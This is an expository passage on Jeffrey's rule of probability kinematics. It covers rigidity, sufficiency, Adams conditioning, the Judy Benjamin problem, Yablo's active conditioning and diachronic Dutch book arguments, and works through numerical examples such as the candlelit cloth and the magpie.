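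People used this idea long before Jeffrey. In *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982), Diaconis and Zabell found a partial anticipation in an 1851 paper by the Oxford astronomer W. F. Donkin, and a worked case in the 1901 edition of W. A. Whitworth's textbook *Choice and Chance*. In Whitworth's problem, A, B and C are in a race. News in A's favour raises A's chance of winning, and the problem is to find the new chances of B and C. Whitworth reasoned that A can lose in two ways, if B wins or if C wins. The news multiplies the chance that A loses by 11/18, so it multiplies the chance of each way of losing by 11/18 too. If B's chance had been 4/11, for example, it would become 4/11 × 11/18 = 2/9. The cells here are "A wins" and "A loses", and Whitworth took it for granted that the news about A doesn't affect the odds between B and C. Jeffrey introduced the rule in his 1957 thesis, and David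 Griffeath and Laurie Snell arrived at it independently in a 1974 paper on the stock market.

Ratios also give a second way to calculate. In *Decision*, Jeffrey wrote f(A) for the ratio q(A)/p(A) and showed that

f(A) = f(E1) p(E1|A) + f(E2) p(E2|A) + ... + f(En) p(En|A).

The old probabilities of green, blue and violet given a sale are 3/14, 3/14 and 8/14. The formula gives (7/3 × 3/14) + (5/6 × 3/14) + (1/8 × 8/14) = 3/4, which matches the fall in the probability of a sale from 0.56 to 0.42. This version suits someone who has no definite credence in a sale or in the colours, but knows how probable each colour would be if the cloth sold and by what factor the candlelight changed each colour's probability. The original version suits someone like the pathologist, whose new credences in the cells are definite but whose old ones may not be.

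The ratios depend on the prior, however. Wagner points out in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that a proposition's probability can double only if it started at 1/2 or below. Likewise, the probability of green could be multiplied by 7/3 only because it started at no more than 3/7. Bayes factors, which compare odds instead of probabilities, don't have this limit.

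### Sufficient statistics

Diaconis and Zabell recognized rigidity as a case of sufficiency, an idea statisticians already had. A summary of some data is *sufficient* for a family of probability distributions if all the distributions give the same probabilities once we know the summary. Here the family consists of the old credences p and the new credences q, and the summary is which cell is true. Rigidity means that p and q can give the cells different probabilities, but must give everything else the same probability conditional on each cell.

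"Updating Subjective Probability", by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, gives an example in which a sufficient summary, the number of successes, can supply the partition. Doctors are planning three trials of a new surgical procedure, each of which will succeed or fail, so there are eight possible sequences. Someone's credences don't depend on the order of the results, so the three sequences with exactly one success, for instance, are equally probable. A colleague then reports that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. This is plainly relevant, but it isn't one of the eight sequences or any combination of them.

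The report contains no information about the order of the coming trials either, so it is reasonable to still treat the order as irrelevant after receiving it. Then the number of successes is sufficient, and rigidity holds for the four cells of no, one, two and three successes. The person only has to set new credences in these cells. Suppose they are 0.03, 0.09, 0.33 and 0.55. The credence that the first trial succeeds is 1/3 given one success, 2/3 given two, and 1 given three. The rule therefore gives a new credence of 0.03 + 0.22 + 0.55 = 0.80 that the first trial succeeds.

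We can also work backwards from a person's old and new credences, p and q, to a partition by putting two worlds in the same cell whenever their ratios q/p are equal. Diaconis and Zabell (Theorem 2.2) proved that this is the coarsest partition satisfying rigidity, provided that there are at most countably many worlds and that p and q give positive credence to the same ones. Someone who saw the six before-and-after credences for the cloth, but didn't know what the evidence was, could recover the three colours by sorting the credences by ratio. If the candlelight had raised green and blue by the same factor, this method would give only two cells, "violet" and "not violet", and Jeffrey conditioning on those two would produce the same new credences.

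### Every change of mind fits

Because worlds can always be grouped by the ratio of new to old credence, every change of mind over a finite set of worlds fits Jeffrey's formula for some partition, provided it gives no credence to a world that previously had none. In the extreme case, each world is its own cell. The probability of A given a world is 1 if A is true there and 0 if it is not, whatever the person experiences, so rigidity holds automatically. The formula then just adds up the new credences of the worlds in which A is true, which a coherent person has to do anyway.

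Jeffrey acknowledged this but thought the choice useless to a human being, since to adopt it "is simply to start over from scratch". The rule is meant to save work. In the cloth example, new credences in the three colours determine the credences of all six worlds. If the person also had opinions on ten further yes-or-no questions, the same three credences would determine those of up to 6,144 worlds, whereas someone who used single worlds as cells would have to judge each one again.

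By itself, the formula allows any change of credences except raising a world's credence from 0. It constrains a person further only when they adopt a particular partition with few cells and judge that the experience didn't change their credences conditional on each cell. This judgment can be mistaken, as it was for the cells "violet" and "not violet". Together with the new credences in the cells, it fixes the person's new credence in every other proposition they have an opinion about. If they find one of those credences unacceptable, they have a reason to doubt the partition.

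### Is it conditionalization in disguise?

In the cloth example, none of the six worlds drops to a credence of 0, so the person doesn't become certain of any new proposition about the cloth's colour and sale. Conditionalizing on such a proposition therefore can't produce the new credences. But a defender of conditionalization can add more propositions, such as one describing exactly how the cloth looked. A follower of C. I. Lewis would expect some such proposition to be available. Diaconis and Zabell asked when it is mathematically possible to get the new credences by adding propositions and then conditionalizing.

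They prove in Theorem 2.1 that new credences q can come from old credences p by conditionalization in a larger space exactly when, for some constant B, q(w) is at most B times p(w) for every world w. The larger space must preserve the old credences in the old worlds, and the proposition E that the person learns must have a positive prior probability.

If q(w) is the probability of w given E, then q(w) is at most p(w) divided by the probability of E, because "w and E" cannot be more probable than w alone. The bound q(w) ≤ B·p(w) therefore holds when B is 1 over the probability of E. To prove the converse, we assume the bound holds for some B and split each world into two versions, one in which E is true and one in which it is false. We give the first version the probability q(w)/B and the second the rest of p(w), which the bound ensures is never negative. The probability of E is then 1/B,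 so conditionalizing on E gives w the probability q(w).

For the cloth, the largest ratio is 7/3, so B can be 7/3. Let E be the proposition that the cloth has a certain look by candlelight. In the construction, E has probability 1 if the cloth is green, 5/14 (about 0.36) if it is blue, and 3/56 (about 0.05) if it is violet. The overall probability of E is 3/7. Conditionalizing on E gives green a credence of 0.30 ÷ (3/7) = 0.70, blue 0.25, and violet 0.05. The credence in a sale becomes 0.42, as before.

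The objection that Jeffrey conditioning is ordinary conditioning in disguise is therefore formally correct for this example and for every Jeffrey update on finitely many worlds, because there is always a largest ratio of new to old probability to use as B. But the representation still requires rigidity, now as the assumption that, given the colour, the look is equally probable whether or not the cloth sells.

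With infinitely many worlds, the bound can fail. Suppose someone's credences about how many calls an office will receive follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so that ten calls have a credence of about one in ten million. The person then comes to give no calls 1/2, one call 1/4, two calls 1/8 and so on, so that ten calls have a credence of 1/2048. The ratio of new to old credence is about 4,800 at ten calls, and it grows without limit as the number of calls increases. No proposition with a positive prior probability could produce this change by conditionalization, but Jeffrey's rule can accommodate it, with each number of calls as a cell. The reverse change does satisfy the bound.

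### Priors after the fact

David Lewis's claim that an ideally rational agent can always put an experience into one proposition concerns agents who have the larger space from the start. Such an agent would already have a credence for each way a cloth might look by candlelight, given each colour it might be, and would only have to conditionalize. Theorem 2.1 shows what this would involve. The procedure is coherent, but that does not establish that people follow it or could.

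The construction in the proof is no evidence that it does. It takes the new credences as given and calculates prior probabilities of the look from them. The new credences don't determine a unique set of priors, either. Setting B at 14/3 instead of 7/3 makes the look half as probable for each colour but gives exactly the same posterior. Because the calculation assumes that 0.70 is the right credence in green, the resulting priors can't help someone decide whether it is.

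To conditionalize on the experience properly, a person would have to disregard it, ask how probable it would have seemed beforehand, and then conditionalize on it. Diaconis and Zabell call this *retrospective conditioning*. They warn that it can be extremely difficult, and cite psychological research by Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgments of what they would have expected. In the example of the voice on the record, they write that a demand for a list of vocal features to condition on would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process". They add that the method doesn't even save work, because finding q(A) this way requires assessing the prior probability of "A and E" for each A, which amounts to assessing q(A) directly.

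*Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1983) describes two obstacles to using Bayes' rule. Evidence may change the odds on a proposition without making it certain, as when clues suggest that a murderer was probably a woman. Or a person may become certain of a proposition they had never thought of, and so had no prior probability for. The colleague's report about the other hospital is an example of the second. One could treat that hospital's 100 operations and the three planned ones as a single series and use standard Bayesian methods, but the two hospitals may have very different patients.

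Dietrich and colleagues illustrate both obstacles with a story from the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Suzumura had interviewed for a post at the London School of Economics, and Terence Gorman telephoned him with the result. Gorman had a thick accent, the line was poor, and English was not Suzumura's first language. Suzumura thought he was being offered the job but was so unsure that he called Amartya Sen to check. To represent the first call as conditionalization, a theorist would have to include every sound Suzumura might have heard and assign him prior credences over all of them. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that he had such credences, or had even conceived of an accent like Gorman's. They accept that such a model may still be useful for some purposes, as long as nobody mistakes it for a description of what went on in his mind.

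Simpler descriptions of the evidence are usually uncertain themselves. Jeffrey recalled walking down Broadway with his wife and gradually realizing that a man with a moustache nearby was David Dinkins, the mayor of New York. There were police officers and cameramen, and an election was coming. The Jeffreys smiled tentatively, the man came over to shake hands, and somebody gave them Dinkins badges. By then they had no doubt. But the apparent police officers might have been actors, and so might the man with the moustache. *Decision* concludes that the propositions the Jeffreys could have stated were "chancy claims about people on Broadway", not reports of what was happening on their retinas and eardrums. Conditionalizing on "there are police officers here" would have required a certainty they didn't have.

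Conditionalizing in a larger space is still a good method when the agent actually has the priors it requires. A problem in Jeffrey's *Probability* concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says that the cab was blue, and a court's test found that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time under similar conditions. Everyone can state the testimony as a proposition and be sure of it, and the test provides its probability given each colour. The probability that the cab was blue is therefore 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or about 0.41. Similarly, a cloth merchant who had recorded how hundreds of green, blue and violet cloths look by candlelight would do better to conditionalize on the look than to trust an immediate impression of 0.70.

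## When is rigidity a reasonable judgment?

If rigidity holds, coherence requires Jeffrey's formula, but whether it holds is a judgment about what a person did and didn't learn from an experience. Jeffrey expressed the condition in terms of relevance, requiring each cell to bear on every other proposition exactly as it did before. He gave no formal test for this and wrote that the rule is "unjustifiable" where the condition fails. Diaconis and Zabell called rigidity "internal or psychological", something a person must check or accept at each update, and wrote that "mathematics has nothing to offer here."

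Rigidity is easier to judge for a proposition A by asking whether, given a particular cell, the experience would have been equally likely whether A is true or false. If the reader on the Shakespeare record was Gielgud, his voice would have sounded the same whether or not he loved Vivien Leigh, so the listener can keep her old credence that he loved her, given that it was Gielgud. If the recording had ended with a tender dedication to Leigh, rigidity would fail, because he would have been more likely to make the dedication if he loved her. Nobody can ask this question about every proposition, so in practice people judge whole subjects at once, for instance that candlelight reveals nothing about customers' tastes.

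The way a person learns something can also disturb their other opinions. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) gives the examples of learning what heavy drinking does by getting drunk, and learning that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. Bradley treats these disturbances as non-rational effects that a theory of updating does not try to describe. Cases in which a person has good reason to change a conditional credence are harder.

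### Symmetry in the surgery example

In Diaconis and Zabell's surgery example, a colleague reports 80 successes in 100 operations at another hospital, and symmetry justifies rigidity. Credences about a series of trials are *exchangeable* if the credence in any sequence of results depends only on how many successes it contains. The person who hears the report has exchangeable credences about the three coming operations both before and after it. Rigidity for every proposition about the order of the results therefore follows from the single judgment that the news gives no reason to expect success at one point in the series more than at another.

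Now suppose the colleague adds that most of the failures came early, while the surgeons were still learning. The person comes to think that the three operations have chances of success of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in that order, and that the results are independent of one another. The credence in success on the first operation, given the total number of successes, then changes a great deal:

| Successes in three operations | New credence | First succeeds, given this, before | First succeeds, given this, after |
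|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.296 | 0.333 | 0.108 |
| Two | 0.464 | 0.667 | 0.379 |
| Three | 0.192 | 1 | 1 |

If the person applied Jeffrey's rule to these four cells, using the old conditional credences, they would get a credence of 0.60 that the first operation will succeed, but their actual credence is 0.40. The rule spreads the expected successes evenly over the three operations, and the colleague has given them a reason not to.

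Even with the original news, which says nothing about order, rigidity fails if we add a proposition about a fourth operation. Suppose the person at first thought every possible number of successes equally likely, however many operations there were. Their credence in success on the fourth operation was then 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, given none, one, two or three successes in the first three. If they respond to the news by changing their credences in these four cells to 0.03, 0.09, 0.33 and 0.55, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.80 for success on each of the first three operations but only 0.68 for the fourth, although nothing distinguishes the fourth from the others. The 80 successes are evidence about the procedure itself, so they bear on the fourth operation directly and not only through the results of the first three. The person can fix this by using five cells, one for each number of successes in four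 operations. Whether a partition is good enough therefore depends on which propositions the person wants to draw conclusions about.

### When a conditional credence changes

Sometimes an experience directly changes a conditional credence. An informant told Bradley that a magpie disturbed with young in its nest may dive-bomb the intruder. His credence in an attack, given young in the nest, rose considerably. But he might have had no reason to change his credence that the magpie had young, if he had based it on statistics about magpies.

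Suppose his credence that there were young was 0.40, and his credence in an attack was 0.25 given that there were young and 0.05 given that there were none. The informant leads him to raise his credence in an attack given young from 0.25 to 0.75.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young, attacks | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Young, does not attack | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| No young, attacks | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| No young, does not attack | 0.57 | 0.57 |

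His credence in an attack rises from 0.13 to 0.33. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the cells "young" and "no young", would have changed nothing, because neither cell's credence moved. Ordinary conditionalization does worse, because it makes him less confident that the nest has young, and hearing how fiercely magpies defend their young is no reason for that. The nearest plain proposition to what the informant said is "either there are no young or the magpie will attack". Conditionalizing on it removes the second row of the table and divides the others by 0.70, so the credence in young falls from 0.40 to about 0.14.

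In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005), Bradley offered a rule for such cases, which he calls *Adams conditioning* because of its affinity with the work of the philosopher Ernest Adams on conditionals. Let C be the condition (young in the nest) and let B1, ..., Bn be a partition (attack, no attack). If an experience changes the credences in the Bs given C, the new credence in any proposition A is

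q(A) = p(A and not C) + sum over i of p(A and Bi and C) × q(Bi|C) / p(Bi|C).

Coherence yields this formula if the credence in C stays the same, which Bradley calls Independence, and if the credences conditional on "not C" and on each "C and Bi" also stay the same, which is a form of rigidity. Adams conditioning therefore gives the same result as Jeffrey conditioning on a finer partition, in this case "young and attacks", "young and does not attack", and "no young". Adams conditioning adds a way to work out the new credences in those cells, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, from the single figure of 0.75.

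Dietrich, List and Bradley (2012), in *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, derive ordinary, Jeffrey and Adams conditioning from the same two principles. The new credences must fit the learning experience, and any credence on which the experience is "silent" must not change. Suppose someone learns that rain has a probability of 9/10 given a rainy forecast and 3/10 given a dry one. This is silent about how likely a rainy forecast is, so that credence does not change. The three rules therefore apply one policy to different kinds of input. But the derivation assumes that the input has already been described as a set of conditions on the new credences. Someone unsure whether an experience was silent about a matter faces the same question as someone unsure about rigidity.

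Adams conditioning, like Jeffrey's rule, has trouble with credences of 0. In an example from *Imaginary Kinematics* (Marchetti and Antonucci 2018), a swimmer called Celeste is certain that all swans are white or grey. She sees black birds that look like swans, and a sailor tells her that there are black swans in the area. She wants to raise her credence that a bird is black, given that it is a swan, from 0 to 0.1, but the formula would then require dividing by 0. For such cases, Marchetti and Antonucci instead use David Lewis's *imaging*, which moves the probability of each world to the most similar world in which the new information is true.

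### Late for an appointment

Independence can fail too. Bradley's example is a person who learns that taking the bus is likely to make them late. Suppose their credence in taking the bus was 0.8, and learning of roadworks raises their credence in being late, given the bus, from 0.1 to 0.7. If they walk, the chance of being late is 0.1. Adams conditioning leaves the credence in taking the bus at 0.8 and puts the credence in being late at 0.58. But a person who wants to be on time will now probably walk. If their credence in taking the bus drops to 0.1, their credence in being late is only 0.16.

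Jeffrey's rule can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose we think a colleague has a 0.5 chance of being late if he takes the bus, and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't. We then see him walking towards the bus stop, and our credence that he will take the bus rises to 0.9. Jeffrey's rule gives a credence of 0.46 that he will be late. But perhaps he chose the bus because he knows it is reliable. If that possibility lowers our credence that he will be late, given that he takes the bus, to 0.2, our overall credence that he will be late should be 0.19.

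The colleague's case is less damaging to Jeffrey than the case of one's own journey. To have a credence given that the colleague takes the bus is to suppose that he takes it, and someone supposing this could already have allowed for what his choice suggests. Their old conditional credence would then have been 0.2, and rigidity would have held. The person planning their own journey overlooked nothing of this kind. They revised their plan in response to a new conditional credence, and a rule that keeps the plan fixed is wrong for them.

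They could still reach their new opinions by applying, in turn, Adams conditioning for the roadworks and Jeffrey conditioning for the change of plan. Dietrich and colleagues point out that two such steps, one changing the credences in a partition and the other the credences conditional on its cells, can produce any new credences that give every world a positive value. The person can therefore always fit the formulas to such credences afterwards, but the formulas don't determine which steps to take. Bradley concludes that the forms of conditioning are more like tools in what Jeffrey called the art of judgment than rules of inductive logic.

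### Judy Benjamin

Bas van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981) tests a more ambitious rule with a story based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol gets lost during war games. Half of the area belongs to her own Blue Army and half to the Red Army. Each half is divided into a headquarters company area and a second company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. An officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area. Then the radio fails. How confident should she now be that she is in Blue territory?

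Jeffrey's rule isn't enough to settle this, because the officer supplied a conditional probability and not a credence for each cell. Under the rule that van Fraassen tested, a person adopts, out of all the credences that fit what they have learned, those that add the least information to their old ones. The added information is the sum, over the cells, of q(Ei) × log(q(Ei)/p(Ei)). This rule agrees with ordinary conditionalization when a proposition becomes certain, and with Jeffrey's rule when an experience sets new credences for the cells.

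Let x be Judy's new credence in Red. After the officer's message, she assigns x/4 to the second company area and 3x/4 to headquarters. Using natural logarithms, the added information is the information in moving Red from 0.5 to x, plus 0.131 × x, where 0.131 is the information it takes to turn an even division of Red into a 3-to-1 division. Because the second term is weighted by her credence in Red, lowering x a little reduces the total. The total is smallest when the odds on Blue are about 1.14 to 1, so her credence in Blue rises from 0.50 to about 0.53.

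This rise in her credence in Blue is odd, because the officer gave her no reason to think that she was on her own side. Van Fraassen joked that she seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking, which gets worse as the danger grows. If the officer's figure is 7/8, her credence in Blue is about 0.58, and as the figure approaches 1, her credence approaches 2/3. Grünwald and Halpern observe in *Updating Probabilities* that any uneven odds raise it, so a message that favoured the Red *second company* area would have reassured her too. If she knew that the officer was about to quote some uneven odds, she could have predicted the rise before he spoke.

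Adams conditioning keeps Blue at 0.50 and divides the other 0.50 into 0.125 and 0.375. The two answers also correspond to two ways of measuring the smallest change. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn 2009) describes a measure of distance that yields Adams conditioning. It is van Fraassen's measure with the old and new credences swapped, so each term is p(Ei) × log(p(Ei)/q(Ei)). For Judy, the sum is smallest when x is 0.50. Both measures give Jeffrey's rule when an experience fixes a positive credence for every cell, so agreement with that rule is no reason to prefer either one here. Jeffrey thought the link between his rule and the smallest change showed only that someone had found a suitable notion of closeness. In his view, such principles didn't justify the rule, though they might suggest further rules for cases where no interesting partition is rigid.

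Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, defends the minimum-information answer, arguing that an intuitive approach to the case supports it. P. M. Williams, whose work van Fraassen was discussing, gave another argument. If the officer's figure were 1, Judy would be certain that she was not in the Red second company area. Conditionalizing on that gives Blue 0.50/0.75, or 2/3, which is the limit of the minimum-information answers as the figure approaches 1. Her credence in Blue should presumably change smoothly, so it has to start rising before the figure reaches 1.

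Williams's argument assumes that a Judy who heard the figure 1 would learn *only* that she was not in the Red second company area. The magpie example gives a reason to doubt this, since learning a conditional isn't always the same as learning that one combination is false. The way in which the officer arrived at his figure also matters. He could have reached 3/4 by any of these routes:

| Basis for the officer's figure | Red second company | Red headquarters | Blue |
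|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols dropped in Red territory usually end up near headquarters | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Searchers have covered two thirds of the Red second company area without finding her | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| She described a landmark three times as common in the Red headquarters area as in any other quarter | 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.333 |

In every row, headquarters has a probability of 3/4 given Red. The search makes the Red second company area less likely and leaves the other quarters in their old proportions, so Blue becomes more likely. The landmark makes the Red headquarters area more likely relative to everywhere else, so Blue becomes less likely. Since the officer says he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, and mentions neither a search nor a landmark, 0.50 is the most natural probability for Blue. But that answer rests on a judgment about the officer and doesn't follow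 from the 3/4 alone.

Learning a conditional can raise a person's credence in its "if" clause. Suppose someone has noticed removal boxes outside a neighbour's house and then hears that if she got a job in another city, she will move there. This makes it more likely that she got the job, because a move would explain the boxes. Adams conditioning would leave the credence that she got it unchanged. McNamara (2024) aims to show that the standard Bayesian rules give the right answers in apparently problematic cases about conditionals, chiefly Judy Benjamin's, once we treat a conditional as a proposition that can be true or false. If Judy thinks that the truth of "if I am in Red territory, I am in the headquarters area" is independent of whether she is in Red, she can use this proposition and its negation as cells. Raising her credence in it from 1/2 to 3/4 by Jeffrey's rule then leaves her credence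 in Blue at 0.50. The judgment of independence takes the place of Bradley's condition on C, and in the neighbour's case the boxes are a reason to reject independence.

### Simplified and full descriptions

Grünwald and Halpern studied when it is safe to ignore how information arrived. They distinguish a "naive" space, which contains only the possible states of the world, from a "sophisticated" one, which also contains what the person might have observed or heard in each state. In one of their examples, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names b. If a conditionalizes on "b will be executed" in the naive space, his chance of survival seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But the jailer had to name b if c is to be spared, whereas he could have named either b or c if a is to be spared. If he chose at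 random in that case, a's chance is still (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3.

Ordinary conditionalization in the naive space is correct exactly when the observation was equally likely in every state that it leaves open. Jeffrey conditioning similarly requires that, for each cell, the experience was equally likely in every state in that cell, though its likelihood can differ between cells. In the cloth example, this means that, given the cloth's colour, its look by candlelight must not depend on whether it will sell. Grünwald and Halpern call this requirement "even more stringent" than the one for ordinary conditioning, and their examples suggest that few interesting situations meet it. In one favourable kind of case they describe, every possible observation concerns the same partition, and some prior in the full space then always satisfies the condition for all the observations together.

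Small departures from rigidity usually do little harm. Suppose green cloth that sells is a little glossier than green cloth that doesn't, and so is 10 per cent more likely to have that look by candlelight. The credence in a sale, given green, should then rise from 0.40 to 0.44/1.04, or about 0.42. Assuming rigidity would give an error of about two percentage points. The error is much larger in the three prisoners problem, where the probability of the jailer's answer differs by a factor of two between the hypotheses.

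The theorem is more useful for stating what rigidity commits a person to than for replacing the judgment. Building the full space for Judy Benjamin would mean listing everything the officer could have said and how probable each remark was in each location. Grünwald and Halpern remark that she would almost certainly not have had such a space in mind before her call, and could not have known what form it should take until she heard the answer. They also report a result by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld that no full space makes conditionalization agree with the minimum-information rule in her case. In a simple version, the officer was certain to quote uneven odds. The average of her possible new credences in Blue, weighted by how likely she thought each message, must equal her old credence of 0.50. But the minimum-information rule raises her credence in Blue after every such message, so the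 average would be above 0.50.

### Learning how a proposition is true

Stephen Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) raises a related objection to ordinary conditionalization. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and someone learns that Al's or Betty's landed heads. Conditionalizing on this gives a credence of 1/3 that both did, and so 1/6 that all three did. That is right if a sign merely announces that Al's and Betty's coins didn't both land tails.

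Suppose instead that the person sees one of the two coins land heads but can't tell whose it is, and a curtain hides the other. Their credence that both landed heads should now be 1/2, and their credence in three heads should be 1/4. In another version, the person twice glimpses a coin lying heads up, and may or may not have seen the same coin both times. If their credences are 1/4 that they saw Al's coin twice, 1/4 that they saw Betty's twice, and 1/2 that they saw one of each, then their credence that both coins landed heads is 3/4. In every version the person becomes certain that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads, but in these two they also learn something about *how* this is true. The probability of two heads, given at least one, rises from 1/3, so the update is not rigid.

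Yablo proposes a rule called *active conditioning* for these cases. The person considers what they may have observed, such as Al's coin landing heads or Betty's coin landing heads. Their new credence in a hypothesis H is the average of their old credences in H given each possibility, weighted by how likely they now think each one is. When the person sees one coin, their new credence in two heads is (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

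Jeffrey could reply that this is his own formula with well-chosen cells. His rule allows cells about what somebody saw as well as cells about coins or cloth. For the two glimpses, the cells can be "I saw Al's coin twice", "I saw Betty's twice" and "I saw one of each". If the choice of which coins to show didn't depend on how they landed, the old probabilities of two heads given these cells are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Jeffrey's rule then gives 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2 = 3/4, as Yablo wants. Cells about the coins themselves also work. A person who sees one coin can give 1/4 to heads for Al alone, 1/4 to heads for Betty alone and 1/2 to heads for both, and the rule then gives the right credence of 1/4 in three heads.

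Yablo anticipates the second of these choices and objects that nobody simply *sees* that two heads has a probability of 1/2. The person has to work it out from what they saw, so most of the updating is over before they have credences for those cells. This is a good reason to prefer cells about what was seen, but it is an argument about which partition to use. Yablo himself describes active conditioning as a "Jeffrey-style generalization" of Bayes' rule.

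A defender of ordinary conditionalization also has an answer, at least when the person sees one coin. The person knows for certain that the coin on the left landed heads, and conditionalizing on that gives 1/2. Yablo objects that a full statement of the evidence would often be bafflingly complex, and that nobody could see in advance what it implied. This objection is weak for the single coin but stronger for the two glimpses, where the person's credence that both were of the same coin may depend on details of its appearance that they can't put into words.

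Finer cells do not capture Yablo's claim that logically equivalent statements can differ as evidence. Suppose a patient thinks a sprain and a break are independent, with a credence of 1/2 in each, and a doctor says that the ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so conditionalizing on it leaves the credence in a break at 1/2. Yablo holds that the credence should rise, to 3/4 if the patient thinks it equally likely that the doctor's evidence was of a sprain alone or of both injuries. Jeffrey assigns probabilities to propositions, so he could not give the two statements different weight as such. He could still reach 3/4 by using the two possibilities about the doctor's evidence as cells and treating the choice of words as a clue to what the doctor found.

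Dividing the possibilities into finer cells would be a trivial answer to Yablo if each cell had to contain a single world, but three cells are enough for the two glimpses. With those three cells, the person can keep all their old opinions about Cleo's coin.

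## Is it irrational to update any other way?

The examples of the magpie, the bus journey and the two glimpses of a coin show that a person can have good reason to depart from Jeffrey's rule on a given partition. Jeffrey claimed less for the rule than many of its defenders have. On his account, someone who accepts rigidity but departs from the rule is incoherent, and where rigidity fails, nothing justifies the rule.

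This answer seems to permit some strange behaviour. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.80 that a piece of cloth will sell if it is violet. They look at it by candlelight and learn nothing about customers, but their credence that it will sell if it is violet falls to 0.60. Their credences were coherent both before and after they looked, so they can describe the change as a failure of rigidity. Several philosophers have tried to prove that this person is irrational.

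### A Dutch book over time

The first proof of this kind concerned ordinary conditionalization. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose the person's credence that the cloth is violet is 0.40, and tomorrow, in daylight, they will learn whether it is. If it is violet, they plan to adopt a credence of 0.60 in a sale, although conditionalizing would give 0.80. A bookie knows this plan but otherwise knows no more than they do. Today the bookie sells them a bet on a sale, with the price refunded if the cloth isn't violet, and a small ticket on violet. Tomorrow, if the cloth is violet, the bookie buys a $1 ticket on a sale from them at their new price.

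| The person's trades | Violet, sells | Violet, does not sell | Not violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional bet for $0.80 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 | $0 |
| Buys a ticket paying $0.10 if violet, for $0.04 | +$0.06 | +$0.06 | −$0.04 |
| Sells a ticket on a sale for $0.60, if violet | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | no trade |
| Total | −$0.14 | −$0.14 | −$0.04 |

The person regards each trade as fair when they make it, and they lose money whatever happens. If they had planned to go above 0.80, the bookie would have reversed the first and third trades.

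A sure loss from bets made at different times isn't always a sign of irrationality. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes someone who buys a $1 ticket on a proposition for $0.60, then meets contrary evidence and lowers their credence to 0.40. If they now pay $0.60 for a $1 ticket on the proposition's negation, they have spent $1.20 to get back $1. Nobody could have arranged this in advance, since the evidence might have gone the other way. Lewis's bookie can arrange the loss because the person has a fixed plan for updating and the bookie knows everything they might learn. The bookie couldn't exploit someone who chose new credences at random.

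Skyrms proved the converse in 1987. If the propositions a person might learn form a partition, and the person plans to conditionalize, nobody can make such a book against them.

### Betting on uncertain evidence

Lewis's last trade requires everyone to see that the cloth is violet, which nobody can do by candlelight. Armendt, in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980), avoided this problem by using a conditional bet for both trades. Suppose the candlelight will lower the person's credence in a sale, given violet, from 0.80 to 0.60, however likely violet then seems. They buy the conditional bet for $0.80 before they look and sell it for $0.60 afterwards. They lose $0.20 if the cloth is violet and break even if it isn't. Adding the small ticket on violet again produces a loss either way, of $0.14 if the cloth is violet and $0.04 if it isn't. The person can make both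 trades without being certain of the colour, although someone must eventually establish it to settle the bets.

A more complicated rule might lower this conditional credence when violet comes to seem improbable and raise it when violet comes to seem probable. The bookie can then make the first bet conditional on the cloth being violet and the person's new credence in violet being low. This works only if the person would still price the bet at $0.80. Armendt therefore assumes that, given the colour, information about the person's later credence in it makes no difference to their credence in a sale.

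The assumption is often reasonable. Given that a coin is fair, the probability of heads on the tenth toss is 1/2, whatever someone will think about the coin after nine tosses. But the assumption fails for propositions connected with the person's state of mind. For example, if a draper will display a cloth in the window only when she is confident that it is violet, a violet cloth is more likely to sell if she becomes confident. Armendt concluded that departing from Jeffrey's rule on such propositions need not lead to a Dutch book.

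Armendt also allowed that something besides the new credences in the cells might influence the new conditional credences, and asked what this could plausibly be. Bradley's magpie example suggests an answer: the content of what someone says. Given that there are young in the nest, an attack is more likely if an informant says that magpies attack than if the informant says they don't. The independence assumption then fails, and so does the bookie's strategy. So the Dutch book works against a person who plans to change a conditional credence without evidence that bears on it, like the person with the violet cloth, but not against someone whose experience supplies such evidence. Jeffrey drew the same distinction when he asked whether rigidity held.

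Skyrms's version of the argument, also from 1987, adds a second stage of learning. First the person sees the cloth by candlelight, which might leave them with any credences in the colours. Then daylight reveals the colour. By Lewis's argument, the person must update their candlelight credences at the second stage by conditionalizing on the colour. If the candlelight has lowered their credence in a sale given violet to 0.60, and the cloth proves to be violet, their credence in a sale will be 0.60. The bookie can therefore use Lewis's original trades, making the first two before the candlelight and the third after daylight. Skyrms also proved that a person who follows Jeffrey's rule is safe from the bookie in this two-stage situation.

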